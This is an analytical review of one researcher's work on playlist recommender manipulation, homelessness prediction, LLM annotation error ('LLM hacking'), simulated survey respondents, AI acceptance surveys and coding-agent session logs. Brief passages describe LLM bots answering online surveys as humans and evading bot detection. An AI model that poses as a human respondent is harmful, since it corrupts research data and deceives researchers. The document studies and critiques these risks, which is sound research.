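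Streaming services recommend songs to follow the ones already in a playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of the model that Deezer, a large streaming service, had deployed to its users. They trained it on a Spotify dataset of one million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017. The trained model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of the artists.

The model learns which songs tend to follow which sequences, scores every song as a possible continuation, and recommends only the top few. A song just below the top few gets nothing, so fans who scatter a song at random waste most of their effort. The study offers two ways of choosing the position, each of which adds one song per playlist and changes nothing else:

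- *InClust* puts the new song directly before a popular one. The fans pool their playlists, find the song that occurs most often, insert the new song before it wherever it appears, and repeat the procedure with the playlists left over. Sequences that lead up to the same hit look alike to the model, so the insertions reinforce each other.
- *DirLoF* puts the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Close to half of the tracks in the dataset occur only once. If the model has seen a song once, a single insertion can outweigh everything else it knows about what comes next.

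Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by amplification. If a share $c$ of playlists contains the insertion, and $S(c)$ is the share of other playlists for which the model then recommends the song, amplification is

$$\text{Amp}(c)=\frac{S(c)-S(0)}{c}.$$

A value of 1 means that the song is recommended in proportion to its presence in the data. The averages for small collectives were:

| Position of the new song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% | 0.2% |
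|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| DirLoF | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

InClust began to work at about 0.1% and reached an amplification of 10 at 2%, where it beat DirLoF.

The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 40 times with less than 0.01% of the training data. That figure compares the song with an average song that appears equally often, and such songs get fewer recommendations than their share of the data. Amplification itself peaked at about 25. The paper is not quite consistent about the size of the group. Its introduction mentions as few as 60 playlists, while the detailed results put the peak at 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists. Either group is tiny, but so is the song's audience at about 0.6% of playlists (25 times 0.025%), though that could still matter to a new artist.

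DirLoF is hard to use in practice because fans do not know which songs are rare across the whole platform. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner collected the stream counts that Spotify displays and used them as a guide. Although the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2017 or earlier, a collective with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the amplification possible with full information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half.

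Every recommendation the song gains takes the place of another song. The losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and no competing artist suffered noticeably. Even for collectives with more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The fans' own recommendations stayed as good as before. This distinguishes the method from ordinary data poisoning, in which attackers typically invent fake users and disregard the damage they cause.

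It is less certain that the method would work for real fans. The simulated collectives were random samples of users, but fans of one artist tend to like similar music, so they might have fewer distinct rare songs to exploit. The experiment also included only one collective, and the platform did not respond to it. If hundreds of fan clubs used the method, they would compete for the same few places, a situation Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave to future work. They also warn that a famous artist's fans, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the method to widen the gap it is meant to narrow.

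### Finding tenants before they lose their homes

The Carnegie Mellon project worked with the Department of Human Services of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county pays the overdue rent of some tenants facing eviction. To get this help, tenants have to know about a helpline, call it, prove they are eligible and wait while the county works through its list in order. Some lose their homes before their turn comes, and many never call.

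Vajiac and colleagues proposed that the county identify the people at greatest risk of homelessness and contact them first. They linked eviction court records to county and state data on shelters, public housing, mental and physical health, child welfare and benefits, covering January 2012 to August 2023. They computed about 7,000 features per person from these records. For everyone with a recent eviction case who was not currently homeless, the models predicted whether they would use homelessness services within the next 12 months. Each model listed the 100 people at highest risk, because the county could help about 100 a month.

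Such a project can easily produce misleading results. In one early version, a missing birth date strongly predicted whether someone would become homeless. The database stored only the latest known age, so people who contacted social services after the prediction date had their ages filled in afterwards. The model was therefore using information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. To guard against this, the team always trained the model on data up to a given date and tested it on what happened next.

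On average, about 20 of the 100 people on the best models' lists became homeless within the year, compared with 2 of 100 people chosen at random. With the best simple rule, which ranked people by how recently they had last used homelessness services, the number was about 15. Vajiac and colleagues reported an improvement of at least 20% over that rule. They also ran a model alongside the existing process without acting on its predictions. Of the 100 people it listed in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services within a year, and 17 of those 22 had neither requested nor received rental assistance.

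The most important comparison is for people whom the current process overlooks. In a typical group of tenants, about 75 became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had never applied for help. The model identified 28% of the 50, or 14 people, while the simple rule identified 23%, or 11 or 12. So most of the benefit comes from contacting people who haven't applied, and machine learning adds two or three more per list. That gain is worthwhile because people's homes are at stake, but a county without data scientists could get most of the benefit by applying the simple rule in a spreadsheet.

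The model also found 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, although the two groups are about equal in size. In one group studied, over 80% of the people who got rental assistance had no history of homelessness. If the county had replaced its waiting list with the model, it would have moved help away from people with no such history.

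To assess fairness, the team measured what share of the people who would become homeless the list caught in each group. Black residents were 14% of the county's population but 60% of those who became homeless, so instead of strict parity, the team wanted the list to catch a larger share of Black residents who would become homeless than of white residents who would. With the two best models, the share was 1.34 and 1.14 times that for white residents. For women, it was 0.9 and 0.87 times the share for men. The team calls the system "fair and equitable across race and gender" in the paper's abstract, which overstates the result for gender, but writes in the main text that the problem needs more attention.

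Even if a model predicts homelessness well, giving money to the people it identifies may not prevent it. The people at highest risk often had a recent mental health crisis, and a month's rent may help them less than it helps someone who has just lost a job. Only a trial can show whether the money works. Vajiac and colleagues first considered randomly withholding assistance from eligible people, which raises an ethical problem. According to the update in Baumann's thesis, the county and the team chose a design in which the department still serves everyone who asks, and the model adds people who have not asked. The system now produces weekly lists of about 30 people, and someone who already knows the family, such as a child welfare case manager, contacts them. The randomized trial began in early 2025. Baumann reports no results from it in the thesis, which was approved that June, and names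 uncertain funding as a continuing problem.

### The thesis

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* collects eight papers under three aims. "Measure" covers the insurance paper and the framework based on theories of justice. "Decompose" covers Bias on Demand and the papers on feedback loops and advertising, which examine the parts of a system to find where unfairness arises. "Fix" covers the papers on optimal decision rules, playlists and rental assistance. The order makes sense, since people must measure and trace unfairness before they can repair it. But the rental assistance project fits the third aim only loosely, because it corrects no unfair algorithm and its main achievement is to replace a queue with outreach.

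Baumann acknowledges that his work deals almost entirely with group fairness, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Many organizations lack that information or are not allowed to use it. Post-processing works only if whoever controls the decision rule agrees to change it, which he says is why he turned to collective action. He also acknowledges that the playlist strategies depend on a recommender that uses the order of songs, and that the rental model is specific to one county.

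The conclusion discusses generative AI, which the public now uses directly through chatbots and search engines. Baumann expects people with little technical knowledge, or whose languages are poorly represented, to have more trouble getting good information from these systems. He argues that comparing groups remains necessary but that the tests have to change, because a general-purpose system has no single decision to check. Evaluators will need to look at how different groups use the system and how it affects them. For products that combine several components, he suggests testing each component separately to find where the product fails.

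He also wants affected communities to help shape such systems. His own projects do this only partly. The Allegheny team consulted residents, but the department chose the goal and controls the money. The playlist study gives users real influence, but so far only in a simulation.

In his thesis, Baumann also warns that scientists are adopting machine-learning models faster than anyone can establish how reliable they are. He was already working on that problem by the time the university approved the thesis. He had joined the MilaNLP Lab in Milan as a visiting researcher in January 2025, according to the lab's page.

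## The move to Bocconi and the study of LLM annotation, 2025

Baumann spent the first half of 2025 as a visitor at MilaNLP, the natural language processing group of Bocconi University in Milan, while finishing his Zurich doctorate. The group studies large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce and classify language. Much of its work is about society as well as software, and it had 15 papers at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main conferences. On 29 July, Baumann announced on Bluesky that he had joined MilaNLP as a postdoc with Dirk Hovy to work on language models and computational social science.

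MilaNLP's profile of Baumann also lists political fact-checking with LLMs among his interests. Two days after the announcement, he was in Vienna to present *RAG Is Not Enough*, a paper on fact-checking during the 2024 US presidential election, at an ACL workshop (Underline, 2025). His co-authors included Aleksandra Urman and his doctoral supervisor, Anikó Hannák. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common way to reduce a model's factual errors by searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. According to Baumann's summary, RAG does not solve the limitations of LLM fact-checking.

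Urman and Hovy were also among the six co-authors of *Large Language Model Hacking*, which Baumann released in September 2025 and revised in October. Baumann claimed in his announcement that with LLMs as annotators "you can produce any scientific result you want". The paper still seems to be a preprint. It is not among the five conference publications by Baumann up to 2026 listed in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, though the index might not show it if a social science journal had accepted it.

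### How a labelling error becomes a finding

A political scientist who wants to know whether one party's speeches are more hostile than another's needs to label every speech, a task called annotation. Trained assistants used to do this, but many researchers now use an LLM instead. They have to choose a model, a prompt and some settings, and Baumann's team call each combination a configuration. LLM hacking means reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of that choice, by accident or on purpose.

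The team measure the risk and feasibility of LLM hacking. *Risk* is the chance of a wrong conclusion, averaged over all reasonable configurations. This is roughly the chance of error for an honest researcher who picks one configuration and sticks with it. *Feasibility* is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives a particular wrong answer. It matters when someone tries every configuration and reports the one they like.

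The second case sounds a lot like p-hacking, in which a researcher varies the analysis until the p-value drops below 0.05. Baumann's team say that p-hacking changes how someone analyses the data, while LLM hacking changes the data. The computer scientist Dallas Card disagrees, arguing in the blog post *Language Model Hacking* that the texts are the data and running a model over them is already analysis, so LLM hacking is a special case of p-hacking. That seems right for deliberate manipulation. Accidental LLM hacking is different, because even a disciplined researcher who commits to one configuration and runs one test can get a false result.

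For example, suppose a trait occurs in exactly 20% of the texts in each of two groups of 1,000, so the groups do not differ. An LLM detects 80% of the true cases in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of the texts without the trait in group A and 10% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the trait | 200 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 |
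| Measured rate | 20% | 24% |

A standard test comparing 20% with 24% gives a p-value of about 0.03. The LLM labelled 1,800 of the 2,000 texts correctly, so the researcher can report 90% accuracy and a statistically significant difference that does not exist.

This labeller fails what Baumann's fairness papers call equalized odds, because it labels the two groups differently among texts with the same true label. If it had made each kind of error at the same rate in both groups, the measured rates would have matched too. Overall accuracy can't reveal the problem because it combines the groups.

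*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a similar case with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and purely random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with nearly 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on the group, gave 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect.

### Eighteen models and 2,361 hypotheses

To find out how often this happens with real texts, Baumann's team took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets with human labels. The texts include tweets, news articles, survey answers and party manifestos, and the tasks range from spotting humour to classifying ideology. The team then split each dataset in two and asked whether a label was more common in one part, for instance whether right-wing economic statements are more frequent in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. Some splits used information that came with the data,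 such as party or the author's sex, and others used keywords. This gave 2,361 hypotheses.

For each one, the team ran a logistic regression with the human labels and again with each LLM's labels, using 13 million LLM labels in all. They treated the human result as the truth, so an LLM could make a Type I error (finding an effect that is absent), a Type II error (missing a real effect), a Type S error (getting the effect's direction wrong) or a Type M error (getting the effect's size wrong).

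The 18 models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All of them are old by the standards of late 2026. There was no Claude or Gemini model among them, and each answer could be at most 20 tokens (word fragments) long, so none of the models could write out any reasoning before choosing a label. The results for some of them were:

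| Labeller | Overall risk | False positives, where humans found no effect | Missed, where humans found one | Reversed, where humans found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect, so for GPT-4o it is the average of 26% and 36%. This means it is not quite a count of wrong conclusions, although the team often describe it as one.

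The smallest models, at 50%, did hardly better than randomly assigned labels. The larger models missed and reversed fewer real effects but, more surprisingly, the false-positive rate was about the same for the largest Llama as for the smallest. The larger models' rate was 26%, about five times the 5% that a test at this threshold is supposed to allow. Even when an analysis using GPT-4o's labels detected a real effect and got its direction right, the estimated size was within 10% of the human-based estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

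Deliberate manipulation was easy. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one configuration produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Real effects could be hidden in 98.1% of cases and turned into significant effects in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

These figures depend on how many configurations someone tries, and there were at least 90 per hypothesis. Ninety independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one significant result 99% of the time, but these tests weren't independent because every configuration labelled the same texts. Accurate labellers would have agreed with one another, so trying more of them would have done little to help someone get a false result. Even with only the seven best models, it was possible to invent an effect in 69.7% of cases and to hide one in 68.1%.

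### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Researchers usually check an LLM against a few hundred human labels and go ahead if the match is good. Baumann's team found that this check gives limited protection. Risk was generally lower when annotation was better, but one configuration scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and still had a risk of 50% on that task. The type of task mattered more than annotation quality, with risk as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and the framing of issues.

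Risk was also high when the result was close to the significance threshold. If the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the chance that an LLM's labels would produce a significant effect approached 70%. Card points out that this has more to do with the threshold than with LLMs, since a tiny change in the labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. Some of the 31% are therefore near-misses, but the team also found substantial error rates far from the threshold.

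Whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the team could explain. Yet they warn in their abstract that a few rephrased prompts are enough to make almost anything statistically significant. These can both be true, since rewording a prompt can change a particular result even though no style of prompt is reliably safer. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks and likewise found that recommended prompting techniques had inconsistent and sometimes harmful effects.

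The full statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation in errors. A researcher can use it to recognise risky situations but not to tell which results are wrong.

### Why 100 human labels can beat 2,000 mixed ones

The team tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the risk. In the two-group example, suppose a researcher can pay for 100 human labels, 50 in each group.

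Replacing the LLM's labels with human ones for those 100 texts and keeping the rest barely changes the result. On average, the measured rate in group B falls from 24% to 23.8%, and the p-value is still about 0.04. In the team's experiments, both such mixtures and LLM labels alone gave false positives 30% to 38% of the time.

The researcher could instead discard the LLM's labels and test only the 100 human ones. The standard error rises from 2 percentage points to 8, but the test accounts for this and gives a false positive only about 5% of the time. However, it misses most real effects. If the trait occurred in 20% of one group and 30% of the other, a test on a sample this small would fail to detect the difference about four times in five.

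Statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the LLM's error in each group, then subtract it from the result for all 2,000 texts. Baumann's team tested two of them, design-based supervised learning (DSL) and confidence-driven inference (CDI). Both reduced false positives, and CDI brought the rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real effects far more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points.

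In the example, a simple correction of this kind would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, somewhat lower than the 8 points from human labels alone. One would expect a similar improvement in practice, so Card was surprised that DSL did slightly worse on average than using the human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used an LLM.

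The advantage of human labels may come partly from how the team ran the comparison. They drew the human sample from the same labels that they counted as the truth, and the sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset. A test on that much of the data will usually agree with a test on all of it. The advantage is probably smaller for someone with 1,000 labels and a million unread texts, which is also when an LLM is most useful.

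Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that corrections restore valid results at the cost of precision. They recovered much of the lost precision by combining labels from several open-weight models before applying the correction.

Baumann's team recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible, registering the configuration in advance and reporting results for every configuration tried. They also suggest a "multiverse" analysis, which shows the results for all reasonable configurations. Card doubts that anyone can say what all the reasonable configurations are, and running them could be very expensive.

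### Other teams, other data

A month after Baumann's paper, a group led by the political scientist Eddie Yang released a similar study. They relabelled the data of 14 political science papers with 15 LLMs. Yang (2025) reported that the new labels produced widely varying estimates and often changed the original conclusions. According to the reading notes *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, 37% of the conclusions changed. Yang's group also found that DSL needs at least about 600 to 1,000 human labels before it is worth the loss of precision. Baumann welcomed the study as "confirming our LLM hacking findings".

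The agreement matters because Yang's group relied on analyses that political scientists had published. About half of Baumann's hypotheses did not come from the datasets' original information, and Card finds some of them questionable. If texts are split by whether they contain a certain word, that word may influence the LLM's label, and this kind of uneven error creates false effects. Card would have liked more use of the team's random splits, where the true difference is zero. Card argues that most other comparisons have some small difference, and that whether a test detects it depends largely on the amount of data.

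Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme in 30 US elementary schools. The estimated effect of the programme was 0.44 when humans graded the children's essays. When eight LLMs graded them instead, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores were closest to the human ones did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second reanalysis, of economic news on Russian state television, some models reproduced the original finding and others reversed it.

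### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, is the usual defence against p-hacking. It works poorly with LLMs because researchers can try out a released model in private and register the plan afterwards. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register the prompts, the settings and a list of acceptable model families, then run the study on the first eligible model released after registration.

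They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which they assumed was zero. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models. When a configuration produced the false result on one model, it failed on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also followed their own protocol, testing seven configurations that had worked on the previous model on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after they registered. Six of the seven failed.

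The diet result is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a hack as successful if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases, although a significant result would have required 59%. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten, so roughly 70% of such hacks would disappear on the next model by chance. The reviews are better evidence because they have no comparable guessing rate, and Thomas and colleagues report that the protection remained substantial in several further checks. But the protocol only defends against people who tune their prompts. If the next model also flags group B too often, the honest researcher in the example will still publish a false result, and the preregistration will make it seem more credible.

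### Whether newer models change the rates

The main reason to think the figures are out of date is Nakamura, Tan and Yean's *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). They took classification tasks from 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and labelled them independently of one another, using the same instructions they gave 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed among themselves. The LLMs also tended to disagree about the texts that divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and an LLM differ, the human label should not automatically be treated as correct, because the text or the instructions are often ambiguous.

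This is a serious challenge to a study that treats human labels as the truth, and Card raised the same worry about the original paper. Baumann's team had partly anticipated it by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed. But more than a dozen of their tasks had only one annotator per text, so the team could not detect disagreement there. The filter also undermines another of their results, that risk is unrelated to how well human annotators agree. With the disputed texts removed, measured agreement was perfect or nearly so on many tasks, which left little variation to study.

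Still, a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. The LLM in the constructed example was right 90% of the time but led to a wrong conclusion because its errors fell mostly on one group. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on small samples, not how often a test on thousands of texts comes out wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found in November 2026 that the choice of labelling method could still flip the sign of an effect. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, showed in simulations that if researchers never properly define what they are counting, neither a more accurate LLM nor a statistical correction can remove the resulting bias. Unlike a human assistant, who would ask what counts as a protest, an LLM may just return plausible labels.

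None of these studies reruns Baumann's 2,361 hypotheses on newer models, so the 31% applies to GPT-4o and the best open models of its time. Today's models probably miss fewer real effects, given how much size helped with that in 2025. It is less clear that they produce fewer false positives, since a seventyfold increase in size among the Llama models made no difference to the false-positive rate.

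## Simulated respondents, public opinion and coding agents, late 2025 to 2026

Some researchers ask LLMs to predict how people would answer a survey, because surveying people is slow and expensive. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how good these predictions are. Tiancheng Hu of the University of Cambridge was first author and Baumann was second of six authors, who also included Dirk Hovy. The project started before Baumann left Europe. In a Bluesky post in July 2025, during the ACL meeting, he praised Hu's presentation of it.

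### Predicting how a group will answer

SimBench combines 20 existing datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask what people would do in a moral dilemma or a gamble. Others ask them to describe their own personality, rate a joke or answer a factual question. The model gets a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and must predict what share of the group chose each option. SimBench has 7,167 test cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

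The score compares the model's prediction $Q$ with the human answers $P$ and with an even split $U$ across the options:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80% of a group would flip a switch to divert a runaway train, and 20% would do nothing. An even split is 0.3 away from this. A model that predicts 65% is 0.15 away and scores 50, while one that predicts 40% is 0.4 away and scores −33. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

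The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even split. Hu and colleagues say that even the best model's predictions are closer to an even split than to the human answers, but that doesn't follow from the score. In the train example, a model that predicts 100% scores 33 because it overshoots, yet its prediction is much closer to the human answers than to an even split.

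Larger models made better predictions, but extra reasoning before answering did not help. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided. The tuned models followed the task better but put too much weight on one answer. This is a serious drawback for survey research, because surveys are rarely needed on questions where nearly everyone agrees. The models also had particular trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology.

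The models tested are all old, and scores rose steadily with model size, which suggests that newer models would score higher. The benchmark also covers only single multiple-choice questions in English, so a high score wouldn't prove that a model can stand in for people in an interview or an experiment with several steps.

### Bots in real surveys

The task is easier for a bot that takes paid online surveys, because each answer only has to look like one a person could give. According to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built such a bot and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

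Baumann commented on Bluesky in late 2025 that this was "a real problem" but that the core insights were not really new. Bot detection fails because an LLM will answer as a human when told to, and because it is hard to design tasks that are easy for people but difficult for LLMs. But replacing survey respondents with LLMs ("silicon sampling") still doesn't work, because plausible answers don't accurately represent a real population. Baumann wanted survey panels and crowdsourcing platforms to choose their members more carefully and check their quality from time to time, and he welcomed the efforts of Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies.

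Whether bots can pass as respondents is a separate question from how many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and treats distinct risks as one. A later study found that chatbots are not yet infiltrating online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Both teams include Prolific employees, who have an interest in the threat being small. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, nevertheless called the later study "rigorous". She also warned about coordinated fraud by humans. Better panels would help with that too, so Baumann's recommendation still makes sense even if bots turn out to be rare.

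### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

Baumann's own survey research used human respondents. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) compared Swiss attitudes to AI before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. A polling company surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, using quotas and weights to match the adult population.

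The questionnaire described seven decisions, several of which also appear in Baumann's fairness papers: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a therapy and releasing prisoners. For each one, respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide. They also chose the best of four arrangements, ranging from AI alone to humans alone.

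| Average over the seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 24% | 30% |
| AI decision "rather not acceptable" | 23% | 22% |
| AI decision "definitely acceptable" | 13% | 10% |
| Only humans should decide | 18% | 26% |
| Humans and AI should work together | 72% | 67% |

Most of the change was towards outright rejection, but a large majority still wanted some combination of human and machine. In the caption of their opening chart, Baumann and colleagues report that average acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions, but in their results section they report five.

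Baumann and colleagues also report that gaps between social groups widened. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five scenarios and men's in only one, and university graduates' acceptance held steady while others became more critical. The evidence for widening gaps is weaker, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups changed by different amounts. In the paper's main regression, graduates' lead in acceptance over people with advanced non-university training rose from 0.04 to 0.15 points on the five-point scale, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

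The design also can't show that generative AI caused the overall decline. It compares only two points in time, so acceptance might already have been falling before ChatGPT. It also lacks a comparison group unaffected by the boom, since 96% of respondents in 2023 had heard of ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues therefore describe an association and leave the causes to future research. They think news coverage of AI failures probably contributed, but they didn't test this.

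The meaning of "AI" may have shifted as well. The questionnaire defined it with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars and excluded "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", but respondents in 2023 may have pictured a chatbot anyway. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the word "unrealistic" may have discouraged people from voicing concerns about more advanced systems.

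The paper's suggestions for AI governance include citizen advisory boards and supervised trials with public input before wider deployment. The paper also recommends finer distinctions than those in the EU's AI Act, which classes AI in both healthcare and hiring as high-risk. Respondents accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for hiring. This difference is a reason to explain the rules for each use separately, but a poor reason to relax any of them, because a popular system can still do harm.

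### The move to Stanford

Baumann probably moved to Stanford around the turn of 2026. The survey paper, from October 2025, lists his affiliations as Zurich and Bocconi. *SimBench* first appeared in the same month and lists him at Stanford, though perhaps only in a later version. His Bluesky profile already listed Stanford when his newest post there was a recommendation for jobs at MilaNLP with a deadline of 31 January 2026.

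The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) awarded Baumann a fellowship for the stay from a programme that pays for up to two years abroad. According to SNSF's *Postdoc.Mobility* announcement, he planned to study how people search for information with AI tools instead of search engines. His main Stanford paper so far is about programmers, but it addresses the same gap in knowledge about how people use AI tools from day to day.

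### Recording coding agents at work

A coding agent is an LLM that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Developers usually test agents on fixed problems with complete instructions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead collects records of real use. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions, according to the conference abstract. By September there were almost 18,000, with 229,000 user prompts, from more than 700 software projects. The paper's other authors are Xiang Li, John Yang, Diyi Yang and Sanmi Koyejo, the last two as joint advisers.

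The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each conversation with the agent alongside the project's code. If the project is public on the code-hosting site GitHub, the Stanford team's software can find and download the conversations. When a developer saves a change to the project's history (a commit), the tool identifies which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote.

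To see what happened to the rest of the agent's work, the team replay all its edits in order and tag each line by origin. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the user commits 72 of the final 100. The agent has written 120 lines in all, so 60% of its output survived.

The actual figure was 59.4%. Users deleted about 30% of what the agents produced, and the agents overwrote about 8% themselves. The team sorted the sessions into three modes by who wrote the committed code. In "vibe coding", the agent wrote more than 99% of it.

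| Mode | Share of sessions | Agent code that survived | Median cost per 100 committed lines | New security findings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25% | n/a | $1.33 | 0.12 |
| Collaborative | 34% | 56% | $0.92 | 0.15 |
| Vibe coding | 41% | 65% | $2.71 | 0.47 |

Baumann and colleagues call the agents inefficient because so much of their code is thrown away. But a discarded draft may still have helped someone see what they wanted, and a high survival rate may only mean that the user didn't look closely, as the researchers themselves say about vibe coding. The survival rate rose from 44% in the April release to 59% in September. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but over the same period the number of projects more than tripled and the share of sessions using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

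For the security comparison, the team ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files. Vibe-coded commits introduced 3.8 times as many warnings per line as human-only ones. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that agents write code 3.8 times as dangerous, because a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability and a third of the warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts. People may also choose vibe coding for different kinds of project.

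The overall rate was only 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools the same commits, vibe coding can account for only a few per cent of the lines compared, despite making up 41% of sessions, and the human-only commits must be very large. If those commits include copied libraries or generated files, their rate per line would look low however carefully people wrote the rest of the code.

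### A sample of volunteers

Everyone in the data chose to install a new tool and let strangers read their sessions. They are early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code. Programmers at a bank with decades of private code may use agents quite differently. The 41% therefore applies to these 589 enthusiasts, not to programming sessions in general.

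Failures are also missing, because a session never reaches the public project if the user gives up and throws away everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues' success score averages 73 out of 100, but they estimate that it would average 59 if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

### Using LLM labels after warning against them

Counting surviving lines and security warnings doesn't require an LLM, but the team used LLMs as annotators to determine what users were asking for, how well each session went and how often users objected to the agent's work. Baumann had warned a few months earlier that such labels can produce false findings, and the paper cites that warning.

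Two authors first agreed on instructions using 10 examples, then labelled 90 more independently and settled their disagreements, which gave 100 reference labels for each of the main tasks. The team tested 9 to 11 LLMs on these labels with several prompt wordings, and generally kept the best combination of model and prompt. For user objections they used the second-best model, a small Qwen model, because the best one cost too much to run on whole transcripts.

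The small model was right 79% of the time about whether a user was objecting at all, while the two humans agreed with each other 94% of the time. The model found objections in about 46% of turns. With a 21% error rate, the true figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67% if all the errors were in one direction. The rate was about the same in every coding mode, but as with the two-group example of LLM hacking, that comparison is reliable only if the model errs equally in all of them. Choosing and testing a model on the same 100 examples also tends to make it look slightly more accurate than it is.

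Baumann and colleagues say they draw no firm conclusions from the LLM labels and recommend further checks before anyone relies on them. This is sensible, but in their abstract they state without this caution that users push back in 50% of turns. That figure includes both interruptions and the objections labelled by the LLM.

### What others built on it

*SWE-chat* sorts users into types, and the most common is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent carries it out. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) based the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* on this type. They took 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks and had the simulated user begin with a vague request, inspect the agent's work and reveal the requirements gradually.

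The best models solved about half of the tasks when they got full instructions at the start, but only about a quarter in conversation. Most of this drop occurred even without nitpicking. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% with full instructions and 29% with a neutral simulated user who supplied requirements when asked. With the nitpicker it solved 23%, only five tasks fewer than with the neutral user. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the simulated user sometimes never passed on a requirement the agent needed, so some of the failures weren't the agent's fault.

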